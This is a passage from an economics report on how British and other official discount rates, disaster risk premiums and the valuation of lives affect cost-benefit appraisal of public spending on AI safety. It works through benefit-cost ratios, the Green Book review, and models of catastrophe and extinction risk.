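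A laboratory that tests this year's models and closes in year ten is unlikely to prevent a disaster 90 years later. Basic research or a testing standard that other countries adopt might prevent one. An official who does not know when the disaster would happen should average the benefit-cost ratios over the possible dates. If year 30 and year 100 are equally likely, the average ratio is about 4, and most of it comes from the earlier date.

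### Discounting lives

The calculations so far discount a death avoided at the standard rate. For health and life, the old Green Book used 1.5%, which is the 3.5% standard rate minus μg, the 2% allowance for rising wealth. It left out this allowance because an extra year of life is not obviously worth less to a richer person, as an extra pound is. Guidance for flood defence schemes, *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, applied the lower rate to the value of lives at risk and the standard rate to most other benefits.

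Freeman and Groom recommend ending the separate rate. Officials would instead estimate what people will pay for health or safety in each future year, and discount that amount at the standard rate. People pay more to avoid the same risk as they get richer, so the value of a life would rise over time. Under the old rules, the two methods give almost the same answer, because a value that grows by 2% a year and is discounted at 3.5% shrinks by about 1.5% a year.

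The choice makes a much bigger difference to the worked example than the cut in the headline rate:

| Treatment of the deaths avoided | Ratio, disaster in year 30 | Ratio, disaster in year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old standard rates, £2 million fixed | 6.0 | 0.86 |
| Old health rate, held at 1.5% | 10.8 | 3.8 |
| Recommended rates, £2 million fixed | 6.8 | 1.28 |
| Recommended rates, value grows 1.5% a year | 10.6 | 5.7 |
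| Recommended rates, value grows 2% a year | 12.2 | 9.2 |

Under the old health rate, then, the programme would have passed even if the disaster came in year 100. For a disaster in that year, the choice of schedule affects the result only if officials discount lives at the standard rate and never raise the value they place on a life.

A department could arrive at that combination by accident if it stopped using the 1.5% rate but forgot to let the value of a life grow. The supposedly more generous new rules would then lower the year-30 ratio from 10.8 to 6.8. A department should show ministers the result with and without that growth until it has decided how to treat avoided deaths.

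How fast the value of a life should grow is an open question. Freeman and Groom say that about 2% could be an acceptable default, and call for research on how willingness to pay for health changes with income. But they forecast that consumption will grow at 1.5%. For the value of a life to grow at 2%, people's spending on safety would have to grow about a third faster than their consumption. That may be true, but an appraiser who assumes it needs evidence. Growth of 1.5% is the safer choice, and it still gives a ratio well above one at either date.

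Health economists also question whether health should be discounted at all. In the York Health Economics Consortium discussion, Hayden Holmes notes that people cannot save or trade health as they can money, and that many would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier in old age. This is a problem when choosing between treatments, which change how one patient's health is spread over a lifetime. It matters less for AI safety, where the question is whether people survive.

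### The United States and France

American rates differ more from one another than the old and new British rates do. Circular A-94 prescribes 7% for benefit-cost analysis, an opportunity cost based roughly on the pre-tax return on private investment. With year-end payments, this rate gives the worked example a benefit-cost ratio of 2.6 if the disaster would come in year 30 and 0.02 if it would come in year 100. The reinstated Circular A-4 uses 3% however distant the benefit, which gives ratios of 6.8 for year 30 and 0.85 for year 100. The withdrawn 2% rate would have given 8.6 for year 30.

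The rates Vought published in March for cost-effectiveness analysis rise with the length of the project, from 1.1% over three years to 2.0% over 20 or 30 years, because they follow the government's borrowing costs and lenders usually charge higher interest on longer loans. Britain's official rates fall with time, so the two governments treat distant benefits in opposite ways even where their rates look similar.

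France adjusts the discount rate for each project's risk. Since 2021, its guidance has set the rate at a risk-free 1.2% plus a 2% premium multiplied by the project's beta, a measure of how closely its benefits follow the economy. With a beta of 1, the rate is 3.2%, and the worked example has a ratio of 6.4 for a disaster in year 30. If the project's benefits were unrelated to the economy, the rate would be 1.2% and the ratio 10.4. The system is sound in theory, but Freeman and Groom heard that officials in countries with such schedules often ignore them, even in departments that would gain from a lower rate.

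### Whether future people should count for less

Most of the discount rate rests on predictions about growth and risk, but pure time preference makes satisfaction count for less merely because it comes later. At 0.5% a year, wellbeing in 100 years counts for 61% as much as the same wellbeing today, and wellbeing in 500 years counts for 8% as much. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* treats anything from 0% to 1% as plausible. At 1%, wellbeing in 100 years would count for 37% as much.

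Ramsey called discounting wellbeing just because it comes later "ethically indefensible". Impatience may explain why someone would rather have a holiday this year than next, but in that case the person who waits also gets the benefit. Almost everyone who would die in a disaster 100 years from now has not been born yet. Discounting their wellbeing gives it less weight because of when they will be born, and few people would accept a rule that gave people's wellbeing less weight because they live far away.

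Defenders of a positive rate of time preference reply that treating all generations equally would demand too much of the present one, because each pound it invests can benefit all of the many generations that follow. In a simple model where investment always earns 3% and μ is 1.25, a planner with no time preference would have people save 80% of their income. This is a serious objection to the model but weak support for the Treasury's 0.5%, which lowers the savings rate only to 67%. A realistic savings rate would require a much higher δ or a different model.

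A better defence is that a government acts for its present citizens, who care more about themselves and their children than about strangers a century away. A democracy can reasonably reflect that preference. But people's concern for their descendants probably doesn't fade by the same percentage every year, and there is little good evidence on how fast it fades. Freeman and Groom acknowledge this, and keep the 0.5% rate based on the best available evidence and expert opinion.

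Under the old rules, officials appraising very long-term projects also had to show the result with δ at zero. The review recommends dropping this test on the grounds that a present value should be the Treasury's single best estimate of welfare. Officials would instead list the undiscounted costs and benefits by date, so that ministers could discuss fairness between generations separately. For AI safety, dropping the test would probably lose little useful information. The philosophical dispute over δ gets more attention than the assumed growth in the value of a life, but δ has less effect on the result. Setting δ to zero raises the ratio for a disaster in year 100 from 1.28 to 2.0, whereas letting the value of a life grow by 1.5% a year raises it to 5.7.

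### If AI makes everyone richer

The review's plausible range for growth stops at 1.75% a year. Many people who expect AI to become dangerous also expect it to speed up the economy, and in the Ramsey rule faster growth means a higher discount rate. If consumption grew at 5% a year, the review's formula would give:

0.5% + 1.25 × 5% − 0.5% + 1% = 7.25%

With £2 million per life, the ratio for a disaster in year 30 would fall from 6.8 to 2.5. At the 30% growth in Growiec and Prettner's main case, the £14 billion would have a present value of less than £1 million. Taken literally, this method implies that the more growth an official expects from AI, the less it is worth spending to prevent an AI disaster.

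The error is to assume that people grow richer but don't value their safety more. After 30 years of growth at 30%, they would be about 2,600 times richer than people today, and would surely pay more than £200 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. If the value of a life rises in line with income, faster growth raises both that value and the discount rate, and the two effects nearly cancel. The year-30 ratio is then 10.7 with growth of 5% and 10.6 with growth of 1.5%.

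An appraiser has to use the same growth forecast for the discount rate and the value of benefits. Freeman and Groom criticise some departments for assuming growth in benefits that does not match the 2% in the old discount rate. The temptation to mix forecasts is greater with AI because the forecasts are further apart. A department could use slow growth for the discount rate and fast growth for the value of a life, and get almost any benefit-cost ratio it wanted.

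Nobody knows whether the boom will happen, and this uncertainty again pulls the discount rate towards the lower value. Suppose growth of 1.5% and growth of 5% are equally likely, giving discount rates of 3% and 7.25%. Averaging the present values gives a combined rate of 4.5% for a benefit in year 30 and 3.7% for one in year 100. A 50% chance of rapid growth would therefore raise the discount rate for year 100 by less than one percentage point.

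A boom might also leave many people no richer. The g in the formula is growth in average consumption, which would rise even if the owners of AI companies received nearly all the gains. An extra pound would then still matter as much as before to most people, and a discount rate based on the average would be too high for them. Freeman and Groom raise a related question when they ask the Treasury to consider whether its income weights should start from the mean or the median.

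The review recommends that the Treasury reconsider the rate before five years have passed if the OBR substantially revises its growth forecasts, or if real bond yields move well away from the official rate. Bond yields would be an ambiguous signal about AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect to die before then, so either belief would push yields up. The 1.7% yield on ten-year bonds in June 2026 suggests that investors were not expecting either outcome.

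## Catastrophe inside the discount rate, and lower rates for protective projects

For more than twenty years the British discount rate included an allowance for disaster, the L term, of 1% a year. This makes sense for most projects. A bridge is worth nothing if a disaster leaves nobody to use it, so officials have a reason to give the traffic it may carry in 2090 less weight than next year's. The allowance fits AI safety spending less well, because that spending is meant to lower the chance of disaster, which the L term holds fixed.

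### What the 1% was for

L stayed at 1% while the Treasury's description of it changed. Freeman and Groom's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* traces the history. In 2003, L was the likelihood of an event devastating enough to eliminate or radically alter a project's returns. The Treasury's examples were major wars, natural disasters and new technology that made a project obsolete. By 2018 the definition also included a small premium for benefits that rise and fall with national income. The February 2026 edition of the Green Book dropped the mention of technology and described the 1% as "the probability of catastrophic risk".

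The evidence behind the figure was narrower than any of these descriptions. In 2003 the Treasury cited four papers. Three relied on an individual's chance of dying in a given year (1.18% for 1975, according to one paper). The fourth used the perceived risk that humanity would end within 100 years.

L lumped together dangers that should be treated differently. The deaths of individuals hardly affect the value of a bridge, because their children will still use it. Obsolescence lowers a project's expected benefits, so it belongs in the forecast of those benefits, not in the discount rate. Extinction should raise the rate, because saving for a future without people is futile. A disaster that leaves poor survivors should lower it, because they would badly need whatever the present generation had saved for them.

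A rate of 1% a year is high as an estimate of extinction risk alone, since it implies only a 37% chance of surviving the next century. Ord's estimate of 17% a century would add about 0.2% a year. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of getting through this century without a serious setback, which is a much milder outcome than extinction. Even odds work out at about 0.7% a year.

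### When the programme changes the risk

Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% every year, for ever. Suppose also that every year of survival is equally valuable and that there is no other reason to discount. The country then lasts another 100 years on average. A programme that permanently lowers the yearly risk to 0.9% adds 11 years:

1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 years

1 ÷ 0.009 = 111 years

An official who relies on the discount rate to account for extinction can miss this gain completely. The Treasury sets the same rate with and without the programme, so the future appears to be worth 100 years either way.

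A more careful official would enter the averted extinction as a benefit. Each year, the programme has a 0.1% chance of saving the 100 years that extinction would remove, which is worth 0.1 years. Discounted at 1%, these yearly gains add up to 10 years. This total is slightly too low, because a safer country is also more likely to survive to benefit from the programme later.

| Yearly risk with the programme | True gain in expected survival | Gain with averted extinction left out | Gain with it counted, but discounted at the old risk |
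|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99% | 1.01 years | 0 | 1 year |
| 0.9% | 11.1 years | 0 | 10 years |
| 0.5% | 100 years | 0 | 50 years |

The last column understates the gain by the same proportion as the programme cuts the risk. For a programme that cuts the risk by 1%, the error is 1%, which is trivial compared with the other uncertainties. The error becomes serious only for something as large as a treaty that halves the risk.

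A likelier mistake in the worked example is to count the same danger twice. Suppose an official estimates the cut of 0.01 points from today's standpoint, already allowing for the chance that an earlier catastrophe destroys the country. Discounting the benefit at a rate that includes extinction risk then allows for that chance again. If all of L had been extinction risk, removing it from the old schedule would have raised the ratio for a disaster in year 100 from 0.86 to 2.2.

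### Whether a greater danger weakens the case for prevention

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who accept that extinction is likely become less willing to invest in preventing it. In their model, each person faces a constant yearly risk of individual death, m, and humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, M. They leave out every other reason to prefer the present and calculate how heavily different decision-makers would discount the future.

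Someone who cares only about themselves discounts for both ordinary mortality (m) and extinction (M), because either one would kill them. Someone who cares equally about their descendants discounts only for extinction, provided births replace deaths, because the family will still be there to use the savings. A government that adds up everyone's welfare eventually does the same. If m is 1% and M is 0.5%, the selfish person's discount rate is about 1.5% and the family's is 0.5%. Doubling M to 1% would raise the selfish person's rate by a third and double the family's.

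The paper also includes an evolutionary version, in which only the survival of a gene's copies matters. A child carries about half of a parent's genes, so one birth does not fully make up for one death, and some individual mortality stays in the discount rate. For a government, though, the model supports the review's recommendation to leave individual mortality out of the rate.

From these rates, Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to avert it. They allow one exception, for an intervention that people believe will lower the risk, because people can then approve it and revise their estimate of the danger back down at the same time. But this exception covers almost everything a government would appraise as AI safety spending, since anyone who proposes a safety programme claims that it will make people safer.

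The model produces discount rates but does not include a decision about how much to spend on prevention, though one is easy to add. The next table shows the value of a permanent cut in extinction risk, measured in discounted years of survival. It assumes that society discounts at 2% a year for other reasons.

| Yearly risk without the programme | Value of removing a tenth of the risk | Value of removing 0.01 percentage points |
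|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.23 years | 0.23 years |
| 1% | 1.17 years | 0.11 years |
| 2% | 1.34 years | 0.06 years |
| 5% | 1.12 years | 0.02 years |
| 10% | 0.77 years | 0.01 years |

Reducing the risk by a fixed amount is less valuable when the risk is higher, because there is less expected future to save. If a programme instead removes a fixed share of the risk, the case for it strengthens as the risk rises to about 2% a year and weakens only above that level. A 2% annual risk would leave a 13% chance of surviving a century, which is more pessimistic than most of the expert estimates.

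These results also depend on the danger continuing forever. In Jones's model the danger comes only once, so surviving is worth the same whether the risk was 1% or 10%, and a higher risk does not weaken the case for reducing it by a given amount.

Even where the paradox holds, a government should not neglect prevention in favour of other investments, because a high risk of extinction lowers the value of those too. If the yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 2%, the value of a bridge that lasts for ever would fall by almost half, while the value of removing a tenth of the risk would rise almost sixfold. A government that believed the higher figure should therefore build fewer bridges and spend more on safety.

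Growiec and Prettner also use the paradox to explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes, but this is less convincing. They report that people in experiments discount by about 33% a year on average, so another half a percentage point for extinction risk would hardly change anyone's behaviour. They also observe that governments seem to act as though the risk were close to zero, in which case it cannot be making them impatient. Their other explanation, that people dismiss dangers that have never happened, seems more likely.

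### L as a premium for systematic risk

The 1% that Freeman and Groom keep for L is a premium for systematic risk, the part of a project's risk that moves with the economy and so cannot be diversified away. An extra pound matters less to people when they are richer, so a project that pays out mainly in good times is worth less than its average payout.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a slump that halves everyone's consumption. With the review's value of 1.25 for μ, an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much in the slump as in normal times. Three projects each have an expected benefit of £100:

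| Project | Benefit in normal times | Benefit in the slump | Equivalent certain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bond | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| Toll road | £111 | £0 | £88 |
| Emergency food reserve | £0 | £1,000 | £209 |

The last column gives what economists call certainty equivalents. An official can discount these at a risk-free rate, the method that OMB preferred in the withdrawn 2023 version of Circular A-4. Or the official can keep the expected £100 and raise the discount rate for the road and lower it for the reserve. Freeman and Groom find no strong theoretical reason to prefer either method, and recommend that Britain keep adjusting the rate.

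Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in an influential 1970 theorem that governments need do neither, because they can spread a project's risk over so many taxpayers that it stops mattering. If a £1 billion project fails in a country of 70 million, each person loses about £14. The proof assumes that the government receives all the benefits and pays all the costs, then passes on the difference through taxes. It also assumes that the project's returns are unrelated to people's other income, and that each person's share shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

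The economist Deborah Lucas, among others, has objected that the returns on most government investments rise and fall with the economy. Freeman and Groom treat this as an empirical question and decide against the theorem, although one respondent to their survey still accepts it. AI safety spending fits the theorem's conditions particularly badly. Its main benefit is that people stay alive. That benefit does not pass through the tax system, and each person's share of it does not shrink as the population grows.

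How large the premium should be depends on how closely a project's benefits follow national consumption. The standard formula is:

premium = μ × correlation × (spread of benefit ÷ expected benefit) × spread of growth ÷ √years

The spreads are standard deviations, a measure of how far a number typically strays from its average. *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the example of a project with an expected benefit of £100 million in ten years and a 95% chance that the benefit falls between £50 million and £150 million. The standard deviation is then a quarter of the expected benefit. That of yearly consumption growth in Britain is about 2.8%. Even with μ at its old value of 1 and a perfect correlation, the premium is tiny:

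1 × 1 × 0.25 × 2.8% ÷ √10 = 0.22%

The formula gives such a small premium because consumption is steady in ordinary years. Rare-disaster models add a small chance of a collapse, such as a war or a depression, when an extra pound is worth far more. The review takes 0.5% off the risk-free rate because of this chance. The chance of a collapse also makes projects that would fail in one less attractive, which raises the premium for the average project to between 0.3% and 0.5%. The two effects largely cancel for an ordinary project, but both lower the rate for a project that pays off in a collapse.

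With all sources of systematic risk included, Freeman and Groom can justify a premium of 0.5% on welfare grounds. Financial market data suggest a higher premium. Investors in British shares expect to earn about 5% a year more than on safe assets, and the average public project is a little less than half as sensitive to the economy as those shares. Allowing for the government's ability to bear risk more cheaply than private investors, this gives a premium of 1.9%. Other countries with similar systems mostly use premiums between 0% and 2%.

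The review's survey was inconclusive. The median answer was 0.85% among respondents outside government and 0.01% among the eight inside it, though some of those eight may have typed 0.01 to mean 1%. The recommended 1% is a compromise between these sources and could reasonably have been half a percentage point lower or higher.

### The 1.5% rate for social insurance

The review recommends a much lower rate for what it calls social insurance projects, which pay off most when society is in severe decline. The premium for these projects would be −0.5% instead of 1%, so their discount rate would be 1.5% for the first 30 years, 1% up to year 75 and 0.75% up to year 125. Its examples are pandemic preparedness, counter-terrorism measures against the largest attacks, and investments that protect society in wartime. A department could use the lower rate only in exceptional cases and with the Treasury's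 explicit consent.

The next table applies it to the worked example, with the value of a life fixed at £2 million. The middle column uses the review's risk-free rate, which starts at 2%, with no premium added or subtracted.

| Disaster would happen in | Ratio at standard rates | Ratio with no premium | Ratio at social insurance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| Year 30 | 6.8 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
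| Year 60 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Year 100 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

The ratio for year 100 rises fourfold, but the ratio for year 10 barely changes. Lowering the rate is an odd way to reward protection, because people in a slump need help just as badly in year 5 as in year 50, yet the lower rate raises the present value of a benefit in year 5 by only 8%. Certainty equivalents would avoid this problem because they depend on how bad the slump is, regardless of when it comes. They would be the better method for AI safety, where many of the feared disasters are close.

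The lower rate can also exaggerate the value of protection. If the value of a life also grows by 1.5% a year, the social insurance rate gives a ratio of 22.8 for year 100, higher than the undiscounted 14. This implies that preventing a disaster in a century is worth more than preventing the same disaster now. The two assumptions conflict, because the rising value of a life depends on people being richer when the benefit arrives, while the lower rate depends on them being poorer.

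The IFoA's actuaries welcomed the category in August 2026. They consider it close to actuarial thinking about protection and resilience, and want more work on it. But their examples are broader than the review's, and include flood defences, climate adaptation and resilient infrastructure, on the grounds that such projects are most valuable when something goes wrong. The review's narrower test is easier to defend. A flood wall helps when a river bursts its banks, but flooding in one valley does not put the whole country into decline. If every project that guards against bad luck qualified, so would fire stations and most of the road safety budget.

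### Whether AI safety would qualify

The answer depends on the disaster. The easiest case is a slump caused by AI-enabled attacks on, say, power grids and payment systems. A programme that kept those systems working would help people when they were unusually poor, much as counter-terrorism does. However, the attacks would have to be severe for this to matter much. If they cut national consumption by a fifth, an extra pound would be worth about 1.3 times as much as usual. A loss of £75 billion, the size of the smaller disaster considered earlier, is a little over 2% of Britain's annual output and, spread evenly, would raise the value of an extra pound by only about 3%.

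It also matters whether the programme protects incomes or lives. In a slump that halves consumption, each pound of income saved counts 2.4 times as much as in normal times. But people with half the income would pay less to reduce their risk of death. If they would pay half as much, a life saved in the slump counts only about 1.2 times as much as in normal times. A department would therefore overstate the benefit if it applied the social insurance rate to deaths avoided and still valued each at £2 million.

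A disaster is harder to classify if AI has already made the economy richer. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 1.5% or 5% a year, and the disaster can happen only in the fast-growing economy. After 30 years of growth at 5%, people consume 4.3 times as much as today. If the disaster then halves their consumption, they still consume more than twice as much as people do today, and more than they would have after 30 years of slow growth.

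| Situation in year 30 | Consumption compared with today | Value of an extra pound |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 1.6 times | 57p |
| Fast growth, no disaster | 4.3 times | 16p |
| Fast growth, then a disaster that halves consumption | 2.2 times | 38p |

The disaster is rare, so an extra pound in year 30 is worth about 37p on average. A pound saved from the disaster is worth almost the same, so the premium should be close to zero. The ratio in the worked example would then be about 8.6 if the review's risk-free rate still applied. If the disaster took only a tenth of consumption, a pound saved from it would be worth 18p, half the average, and the premium should be more than 2%. The people most convinced that AI will bring rapid growth therefore have the weakest case for using the 1.5% rate, at least for protecting incomes.

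The case for a lower discount rate does not apply to preventing extinction. The covariance formula compares a project's benefits with consumption at the time, but after extinction there is no consumption. If the programme succeeds, consumption never slumps and its beneficiaries keep their normal incomes, so the programme does not give them extra help at a time of unusual need, which is the only justification for the lower rate.

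The value people place on staying alive can still vary with the economy, since it tends to rise and fall with consumption, as the benefits of an ordinary project do. A department that lets the value of a life grow with income therefore has a good reason to keep the standard rate, which gives a ratio of 5.7 for a disaster in year 100. If it holds the value at £2 million, it has a better case for leaving out the premium, which gives 3.2. Neither approach supports a rate of 1.5%.

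## Effects too large for ordinary prices, and losses without limit

Discounting converts future pounds into present ones at a fixed rate. This works as long as a project is too small to change how much an extra pound is worth to people. A safety programme costing £14 per person is small enough, but the disasters it would guard against are not, since they might halve everyone's income or kill everyone.

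### Why present values assume small effects

According to Freeman and Groom, any present value rests on three assumptions: a project ten times as large is worth ten times as much, two projects together are worth the sum of their separate values, and officials can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. If any of these assumptions fails, the project strictly speaking has no discount rate.

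The first assumption fails when a project noticeably changes how much people consume. If someone consumes c and a project adds Δ, their satisfaction rises by u(c + Δ) − u(c). Cost-benefit analysis approximates this as u′(c) × Δ, which values the last pound of the gain as highly as the first. The error grows with the size of the gain and with μ, which measures how quickly extra pounds lose their value.

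Economists have warned about this error since the 1970s, but few had measured it before Dietz and Hepburn (2013) did so in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*. When μ is 1, the ordinary method overstates a one-off gain by roughly half the gain's share of consumption. A project that raises consumption by 10% therefore looks about 5% more valuable than it is.

They also tested two real proposals. One was a hydroelectric dam in Laos, whose construction costs were about a tenth of the country's consumption. Ordinary discounting estimated the dam's value poorly at moderate values of μ, but it led to the wrong decision only when μ was between 3 and 3.75, well above anything the Treasury would use. The other was a worldwide programme to hold carbon dioxide at 1.5 times its pre-industrial level. With μ at 0.5, ordinary discounting misstated the programme's value by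 $25 trillion, or about 30%. With μ at 1, the programme was slightly worthwhile, but two of the three ordinary calculations showed a loss.

The ordinary method undervalued the project in the climate case but overvalued the one in the 10% example. This is partly because Dietz and Hepburn convert welfare into money by asking how much extra consumption today would make people as well off as the project would. At that scale, each extra pound of consumption adds less welfare than the last, so it takes more pounds to match the project. An official who instead asks how much people should be willing to pay for the project gets a smaller number, because each further pound people give up reduces their welfare by more.

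### How large a benefit has to be

Freeman and Groom used the willingness-to-pay version to test whether this matters in Britain. They estimated what a benefit in year ten is worth now to a person who consumes £25,000 today and will consume £30,535 in ten years, then increased the size of the benefit. If the first assumption held, the last two columns of the table would match the first.

| Size of the benefit, compared with £1 | Value compared with £1, μ = 1 | Value compared with £1, μ = 2 |
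|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 99.7 times | 99.4 times |
| 1,000 times | 969 times | 945 times |
| 5,000 times | 4,312 times | 3,872 times |
| 10,000 times | 7,583 times | 6,319 times |

With μ at 2, ordinary discounting values the £10,000 benefit at £6,376, but this person should pay at most £4,029 for it. About two-thirds of the gap arises because £10,000 raises their future consumption by a third, so each extra pound is worth less to them than the one before. The rest arises because giving up thousands of pounds today hurts more per pound than giving up a few. On Dietz and Hepburn's measure, the same benefit is worth £5,946.

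The review treats an error of 10% as large enough to matter. With μ at 2, the error reaches that size when the benefit is 5.6% of future consumption, and with μ at 0.5 when it is 19.4%. Freeman and Groom conclude that even transformational projects will seldom be affected, because the benefit would have to be around £77 trillion a year. That figure is a thousand times too high. They assume 45 million adults, so the sum is:

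45,000,000 × £30,535 × 0.056 = £77 billion

The printed figure is more than twenty times what Britain produces in a year, while the correct one is a little over 2% of it. Few public projects deliver £77 billion a year, so the conclusion still holds for roads, hospitals and most research, but it is much less secure for a programme meant to transform the whole economy. The smaller AI disaster considered earlier would cost Britain about £75 billion, almost exactly the threshold.

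### Losses err the other way

When people become poorer, they give up the things they need least first. Each further pound they lose hurts more than the one before, so today's prices understate a large loss. If x is the share of consumption that remains, the true loss over one year is:

(x^(1−μ) − 1) ÷ (μ − 1)

The loss is measured in years of today's consumption, with each pound valued at what it is worth now. When μ is 2, the loss is 1 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = 1.0 if consumption halves, and 1 ÷ 0.1 − 1 = 9.0 if it falls by 90%. When μ is 1, which economists call log utility, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of 1 ÷ x.

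| Share of consumption lost | Today's prices | μ = 1 | μ = 1.25 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 99 |

The choice of method makes little difference for a 10% loss, but valuing a 90% loss at today's prices understates the harm by a factor of 2.6 to 10.

This can change whether a programme passes. Suppose the £1 billion programme in the worked example cuts by 1 in 10,000 the chance of a different disaster, which kills nobody but halves British consumption for ten years. At £25,000 a person, 70 million people consume £1.75 trillion a year, so at today's prices the disaster would cost £8.75 trillion. The expected benefit is £875 million, and the programme fails with a ratio of 0.88. With the review's μ of 1.25, the loss is equivalent to £13.2 trillion, and the programme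 passes with a ratio of 1.3.

An official could also overcorrect by valuing the whole loss at the rate that applies only to the last pound lost. When consumption has halved, an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much as before. Applying that multiplier to the whole loss would give a ratio of 2.1, which is too high because the earlier pounds lost were worth less. The multiplier is right for a small amount of help that reaches people during a slump, such as an emergency food reserve. Combining the full welfare loss with the 1.5% discount rate for social insurance projects would also be a mistake, because both allow for the greater need of people in a slump.

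### When several disasters threaten at once

The second assumption, that values can be added together, can also fail. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government facing several disasters may be wrong to prevent all of them, even if preventing each one would pass a cost-benefit test by itself.

In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to strike on the same future date unless someone prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and on that date. With μ at 2 and no discounting, total welfare is as follows (the numbers are negative because of the formula, and closer to zero is better):

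Prevent neither: −(1 + 1 ÷ 0.25) = −5

Prevent one: −(1 + 1 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 0.65 = −4.62

Prevent both: −(1 + 1) ÷ 0.65² = −4.73

People would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent either disaster while the other still threatened, so either project alone is worth its 35% cost. Once one disaster has been prevented, people can expect to be richer on the future date and have less to gain from preventing the other. They would then pay only 33% to prevent it, which is less than it costs. The best policy is to prevent one disaster and accept the other.

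Martin and Pindyck give an example with three disasters in which the best project to carry out alone is not part of the best combination. An official who started with the most valuable project and worked down the list would therefore choose badly. In general, the benefits add up while the costs multiply, so the only reliable method is to compare every possible combination.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to rough figures for seven disasters, which do not include AI. With μ at 2, it is worth preventing all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With μ at 4, preventing the climate catastrophe becomes worthwhile, but preventing bioterrorism and storms no longer is. They describe these inputs as speculative, so the way the results change with μ is more informative than the results themselves.

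The effect is weak at the values of μ that British officials use. It disappears when μ is exactly 1, so each project can then be judged separately. At 1.25, judging the projects separately in the two-disaster example gives the wrong answer only if prevention costs between about 30% and 32% of consumption. Below that range both projects are worthwhile, and above it neither is.

Even a cheap programme is worth less to a country that has already prevented other disasters. In Martin and Pindyck's model, a small extra project is worthwhile if its benefit-cost ratio exceeds a hurdle, which rises with each disaster the country has prevented. If it had prevented all seven, the hurdle would be about 1.5 with μ at 2 and 5.4 with μ at 4. An AI safety programme with a ratio of 14 would pass in both cases, but one with a ratio of 3 would fail with μ at 4.

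The model cannot be applied to extinction. To include deaths, Martin and Pindyck treat the death of a given share of the population as equivalent to losing at least five times that share of consumption. This is workable for a pandemic that kills 5% of people, which would count as a loss of at least 25% of consumption. But a disaster that killed everyone would count as a loss of at least 500%, when only 100% can be lost.

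### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The examples so far assume we know how bad the disaster would be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens if nobody can say how bad the worst case is. His conclusion, known as the dismal theorem, is that under certain conditions the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, so cost-benefit analysis cannot give an answer.

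The theorem requires that the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger, which statisticians call a fat tail. Weitzman argues that ignorance is enough to produce one. People estimate how variable the world is from a limited number of observations, so they have to allow for having underestimated it. This makes extreme outcomes more likely in their forecasts, even if the real tail is thin. The theorem also requires that the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that nothing already known puts a firm enough limit on the damage.

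A simplified example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster halves consumption for a year, a 0.5% chance that it leaves only a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it leaves an eighth, and so on for ever. Each step is half as likely as the one before. With μ at 2, the expected losses from the successive steps, as percentages of a year's consumption, are:

1% + 1.5% + 1.75% + 1.875% + ...

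The terms rise towards 2%, so their total grows without limit. A programme that removed a thousandth of this risk would have an infinite benefit, as would one that removed a millionth, so an official could not use the calculation to choose between them.

The result disappears if either the probabilities or the value of μ changes. If μ is 1, the same probabilities give an expected loss of 2.8% of a year's consumption. If μ stays at 2 but each step is only a quarter as likely as the one before, the expected loss is 2.7%. This sensitivity was central to the response of the climate economist William Nordhaus (2010), who pointed out that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on both the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Martin and Pindyck have to rule out such fat tails in their model, because otherwise welfare would have no finite value.

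Robert Pindyck (2011) raised a different objection, arguing that it makes little sense for the value of an extra pound to rise without limit, and that any ceiling on it removes the infinities, however fat the tail. With a ceiling, a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, depending on the other assumptions. In the same journal symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to the particular mathematics.

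The critics are right that an infinite expected loss comes from the formula and gives a finance ministry no information about the world. But their reply makes the result depend on a ceiling that somebody has to choose.

### How a finite value of life limits the loss

Death is the natural limit on the loss, but adding it to the formula requires care. When μ is above 1, the formula treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) explain why a common remedy, setting satisfaction after death to zero, can badly understate the loss. With μ at 2, a person's satisfaction at normal consumption is −1 a year. If death counted as a loss of only that one unit, it would be a third as bad as a 75% cut in consumption, which lowers satisfaction from −1 to −4. Yet most people would much rather live on a quarter of their usual consumption than die.

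Martin and Pindyck use the value of a statistical life instead. In theory, when the risk of death is low, this value equals the total satisfaction a person would lose by dying, divided by the satisfaction from an extra pound. It therefore includes whatever life is worth to people beyond what they spend. With this method, Martin and Pindyck estimate that people would give up more than 10% of consumption to eliminate major pandemics, partly because they also face economic disasters.

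The worked example therefore needs no correction for the size of the disaster, because the programme changes each person's risk only slightly. A programme that cut the risk by twice as much would be worth almost exactly twice as much.

At £25,000 a year, £2 million is 80 years of consumption. Spread over 40 remaining years of life, that values each year of life at two years of consumption. This limits how bad poverty can be, because under the formula there is some low level of consumption at which being alive is no better than being dead. The table shows that level for £2 million and for £10 million, which is closer to the American values.

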